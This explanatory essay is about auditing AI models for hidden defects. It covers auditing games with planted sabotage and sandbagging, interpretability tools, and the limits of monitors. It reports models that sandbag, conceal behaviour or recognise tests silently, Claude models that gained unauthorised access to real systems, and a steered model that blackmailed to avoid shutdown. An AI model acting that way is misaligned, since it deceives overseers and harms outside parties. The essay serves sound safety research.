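As a simplified example, suppose that 20 out of 2,100 conversations contain clear sabotage and score 9 out of 10 instead of 2. The model's average rises by 20 × 7 / 2,100, or about 0.07 points. If individual scores typically vary by 2 points around the average, two equally good models will often differ by about 0.06 points by chance alone. But anyone who sorts the conversations by score will find the 20 near the top.

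In the real exercise, all five models, including the two sound ones, misbehaved in minor and erratic ways more often than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. This raised all the models' scores and hid the rarer sabotage. The auditor worked around this by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues note that the average scores would have exposed all three sabotaging models if the sound models had behaved as well as the released one.

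The result is encouraging for people and agents working together, but it comes from one auditor and five models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The auditor also always had the agent's conversations, so the exercise doesn't show how well a person would do alone.

A month earlier, a team of people had done much worse against models that hid their defect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. This could make a dangerous model look harmless. Two of the five models sandbagged by imitating a weaker model's answers. The other three did not, but the researchers had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

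In the first round, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three sound models and wrote that they were confident only in Cedar, which was a sandbagger. One of the sound models was a copy of a small model they already trusted, padded to look bigger. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

A white-box probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activity, had given Cedar high scores on many of the tests. But the double negatives set off false alarms in other models, and the investigators couldn't be sure what the probe had learned to detect, so they gave it little weight. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. They found some suspicious features, but the original, sound Llama model also had a refusal feature that an auditor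 could have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

In the second round, the investigators could also train the models. After training on a single correct solution, Cedar did much better on the tests, and the investigators became 96% sure that it had been sandbagging. They classified two of the five models correctly this time. The same training raised the score of one model that was not sandbagging by 10 percentage points on a science test, and they continued to accuse it of sandbagging.

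## Whether the human limits carry over to audits of frontier models

Developers audit their most capable systems, known as frontier models, for defects that nobody planted. If the experiments with heat maps and dog breeds are any guide, explanations won't help these auditors much. The argument needs three premises:

1. People who didn't know which defect to look for seldom recognised it from an explanation.
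2. Auditors of frontier models don't know which defect to look for either.
3. In every other respect that matters, these auditors are no better placed than the people in the experiments.

If the premises hold, explanations alone won't reveal an unknown defect in a frontier model. The third premise is the most doubtful, and it is easy to leave unstated.

The first premise mostly holds. In the 200-person study, no blinded group rejected the defective model. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions. This supports the premise only indirectly, because using a model is different from looking for its defects. However, people who studied Domino's groups of errors wrote correct hypotheses 73% of the time, and most people who saw counterfactuals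 found a subtle colour bias. The premise is best supported for heat maps, concept scores and training-point rankings, but auditors of language models rely mainly on other tools.

The second premise is only partly true, because frontier auditors start with a list of problems to look for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses known and unknown misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise separates fixed tests for known risks from adversarial auditing. Someone who tests a model for sabotage is like a participant who has heard that networks sometimes rely on hospital tags. She knows what kind of defect to expect, but not which requests will bring it out. A list can also draw attention away from whatever isn't on it, as Petri's sabotage-focused summaries did for the agents that Sheshadri and colleagues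 tested.

### Advantages of frontier auditors

Frontier auditors are experts, whereas about a quarter of the people in the 200-person study knew nothing about machine learning. But expertise has helped little so far. The 11 data scientists who examined the income model found 11 of a possible 44 problems, and the practitioners who searched the bird classifier seldom questioned a correct prediction.

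Auditors also have days, not the minutes typical of user studies, but the extra time probably helps only if they have access to useful material, such as the model's weights or training data. In the auditing game with the hidden objective, the team that could only send the model messages failed after more than 70 hours, while a researcher with the weights and training data succeeded in 1.5 hours.

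The ability to intervene is a better reason to doubt the third premise. A participant who saw a canyon highlighted on a heat map had to guess how much it mattered. An auditor of a frontier model can ask it more questions, change its internal activity, or train it a little further and observe the effect. In the sandbagging game, further training exposed one sandbagger, but the investigators misread the effect of training on a sound model, so interventions need a comparison as much as heat maps do.

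Working in teams helps less than one might expect. A single run of Anthropic's auditing agent won the hidden-objective game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Four independent runs would have about the same chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%). The runs beyond four therefore added little, either because they failed in the same way or because the right finding got lost among the wrong ones.

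AI investigators can read millions of transcripts, and experimenters can measure their performance over as many runs as they like. But the tool-to-agent gap shows that an AI investigator can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence, much as people do.

### What makes frontier models harder to inspect

One difficulty is the number of features. The SAE tool that Sheshadri and colleagues built ran 50 prompts through the model and collected the 50 most active features on each token (a word or part of a word). With 20 tokens per prompt, that is 50 × 20 × 50 = 50,000 entries. If one harmless entry in a thousand looks suspicious, the auditor has 50 false leads to follow. The researchers had a language model discard the tokens whose features had no common theme, which shortens the list but might also remove the entry the auditor needs.

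Like the engineer with the arthritis network, auditors of frontier models lack a clean model for comparison. They usually have earlier versions of the model, but nobody knows whether those versions were sound, and the developers have made many deliberate changes since.

Finally, a language model may conceal a behaviour, whereas an image network cannot hide its reliance on a tag. A chatbot can learn to deny what it does, or to behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes as a limitation in its risk report.

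But concealment also makes explanations more valuable. In the human studies, explanations had to add to predictions that people could already see. If auditors can learn less from what a model writes, they have more to gain from even an imperfect view of its internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

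The argument that these human limits carry over to audits of frontier models therefore still holds, but more narrowly. An auditor who only reads explanations will probably do no better than the people who looked at heat maps, and she has far more to read. Her main advantage over them is that she can test the explanations.

### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

Success in auditing games is also a poor guide to real audits if planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to think that many planted behaviours are easier to find. Researchers often plant a behaviour by fine-tuning an existing model, or training it further, on texts that all concern the same narrow subject.

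Minder and colleagues took 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. They ran the first few tokens of each through the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activity h in a middle layer. For each of the first five token positions, they then averaged the difference over all the texts:

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. They used Patchscope to translate it into the words it most resembles, and they steered the model by adding a multiple of δ to its activity while it answered everyday requests. One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included the phrase "cozy cat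 coffee".

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It did over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

This simple method works because averaging shrinks the changes that vary from text to text but keeps the shift they share. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activity on every text by the same amount, 0.05, and also causes changes that vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the varying part to about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the constant shift is five times as large as the noise. Such a shift is likely when all the training texts have something in common. The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot covers thousands of subjects,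 so no single subject should dominate the average.

Two further results support this account. When Minder and colleagues removed the constant shift, the models got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, a sign of overfitting. Mixing unrelated texts into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though sometimes the model then learned the planted behaviour less well. The researchers warn that such narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for more broadly trained ones.

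This particularly affects white-box tools, which might pick up traces of the fine-tuning and look more capable than they are. But the way researchers plant a behaviour can also make black-box tools look more capable. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, using plain-text continuation with prompts written by a second model, identified 82.6% to 86.6% of behaviours in models that had learned them from documents, compared with 58.0% across all 56 models. On models that had learned from example conversations, this method's gain over ordinary chat was modest, and it largely disappeared after the stronger training against confessing. All 40,000 documents for each behaviour described it, whereas half of the 6,000 conversations were ordinary, so the conversations were closer to the mixed data that Minder and colleagues recommend.

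Natural defects could also be easier to find in some ways, since researchers often train models with planted defects to deny them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes misbehaviour that nobody planted. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

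Anthropic found three of these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had relied on an AI agent's search to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the search missed a set containing the fourth incident. Staff found that set a few weeks later while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. Auditing games can't reproduce this failure, because the experimenters always give the investigators a model that has the defect. In a real audit, investigators must also choose what to examine, and even an accurate explanation doesn't help if they never open the relevant transcript.

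### Explanations written in plain language

The natural language autoencoder seems to avoid many of the problems that people had with heat maps. It describes a model's internal activity in sentences, so the auditor doesn't have to work out what a bright patch means. But the descriptions can still be false, because training explicitly rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activity. For example, the model that writes the descriptions might put "the user is a doctor" whenever a message is formal, and the model that reconstructs the activity might learn to treat that phrase as a sign of formality. The reconstruction would be good, but an auditor who read the phrase would believe something false about the user.

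The descriptions do contain a lot of real information. In tests on three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and revealed facts that the model could infer from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. Anthropic also used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods, and a reader of the model's answers alone would have missed it. Auditors already knew that models sometimes recognise tests, though, so the finding is closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering an unknown defect.

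Other tools that put internal activity into words also make mistakes. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages measurements over many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the sources of poor readouts, then filters out spurious words. It identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. An auditor who used the original lens could have mistaken a spurious word for evidence.

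The experiments with doctors suggest that people might trust such descriptions too much. Text explanations made doctors trust an AI's findings more without improving their decisions, and a well-written reason for a wrong suggestion made them more likely to accept it. Auditors are more suspicious by profession, but they have less to check a description against than a doctor who can look at the X-ray again, because nobody can tell by looking at a list of numbers whether it encodes the idea of a test. Researchers could measure the problem by giving some auditors descriptions from a different conversation, much as the age-guessing experiment used random heat maps, and recording how many notice.

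Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models in production, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also writes that translating internal activity into text is proving workable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that it expects to improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where researchers can measure progress.

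Because serious incidents are rare, a monitor would have to be very reliable. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand would have raised about 481,000 false alarms there. The same monitor could still be useful as an additional check on conversations that other methods have already flagged.

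### What a clean audit can support

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on how it trained the current models, and on the results of its alignment assessment. Audits are mainly relevant to the last of these.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They thought the risk report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment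 with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report without testing the models. Anthropic could veto publication and redact passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

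Their doubt about the methods matters a great deal, because an audit that finds nothing is only as informative as its chance of finding something. Let p be the probability of a serious defect before the audit, H the share of defective models that the audit flags, and F the share of sound models that it flags. After a clean result, the probability of a defect is

p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

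Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a defect, and the audit wrongly flags 10% of models without one. If the audit catches 90% of defects, a clean result lowers the probability of a defect from 10% to 1.2%. If it catches only 40%, the probability falls to 6.9%, so the auditors have learned rather little. If they measured a 90% catch rate on planted defects but would catch only 45% of natural ones, they would report 1.2% when the true figure is 6.4%, about five times as high.

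### An audit procedure

Several of the failures in these experiments are avoidable. Before opening any explanation, auditors should write down what defects they suspect, what a sound model should look like, and what result would change their minds. The practitioners with the bird classifier assumed that whatever a heat map showed for a correct prediction must be legitimate, and a written expectation would have made that assumption harder to make. It's better if several auditors do this separately, since people often interpret the same group of errors differently. They should also reserve time for ideas that aren't on anyone's list, because auditing agents have tended to fixate on their first guesses.

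The auditors also need sound models as decoys, without being told which they are. In the sandbagging game, the investigators wrongly flagged all three sound models, a weakness that would have gone unnoticed if every model had been sandbagging. The findings of Minder and colleagues suggest that the decoys should have had the same kind of narrow fine-tuning as the defective models, but on something harmless, like the network trained on the balanced watermark set. If only the defective models have had such training, an investigator can succeed by detecting the fine-tuning instead of the defect.

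A separate group should examine the same models for the same length of time with only black-box tools. The 54-person study of dog classifiers had no such group, so it couldn't measure the effect of providing an explanation, which Guo and colleagues call its behavioural value. The black-box group should have good tools, including a second model to write prompts and a text search of the training data if the other group can see that data. Beating ordinary chat is too low a standard, because a plain text search found one of the artificial documents in the hidden-objective game about as easily as an SAE did.

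Auditors should test a finding that rests on an explanation by intervention before they report it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, shows how misleading a description can be. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two features that both seem to mean "green" are active. The texts that activate them most are similar, and so are the words they promote. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other, which turned out to matter for green as a numerical colour code, changed nothing.

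The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so that guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, hardly better than guessing. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features each one influenced. Testing a feature directly is safer than trusting its description.

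Interventions on a model can also mislead auditors. In one test, an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses. Strengthening one feature related to desperation made it blackmail, but strengthening the similar-looking candidates did not. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail when strengthened, but not that the unaltered model is prone to it. Steering towards honesty likewise made models in *AuditBench* confess to faults they didn't have. Auditors should therefore make changes of the same size to unrelated features, and also look for the behaviour in the unaltered model.

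The audit report should state how many planted defects the same team found with the same tools, how many sound models it wrongly flagged as defective, and how many guesses it allowed itself. The report should give these figures separately for each method of planting defects, because an average over easy and hard models would hide how much success depends on how the models were trained. The detection rate on the hardest planted models is probably the safest guide to how well the team would find natural defects.

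Known incidents provide a further check, and Anthropic's wider scan found all four that the company already knew about. This is reassuring, but four out of four supports a detection rate of only 47% or more, as with the four tagged X-rays. Even that assumes any undiscovered incidents resemble these four, which all came from tests built by the same outside partner.
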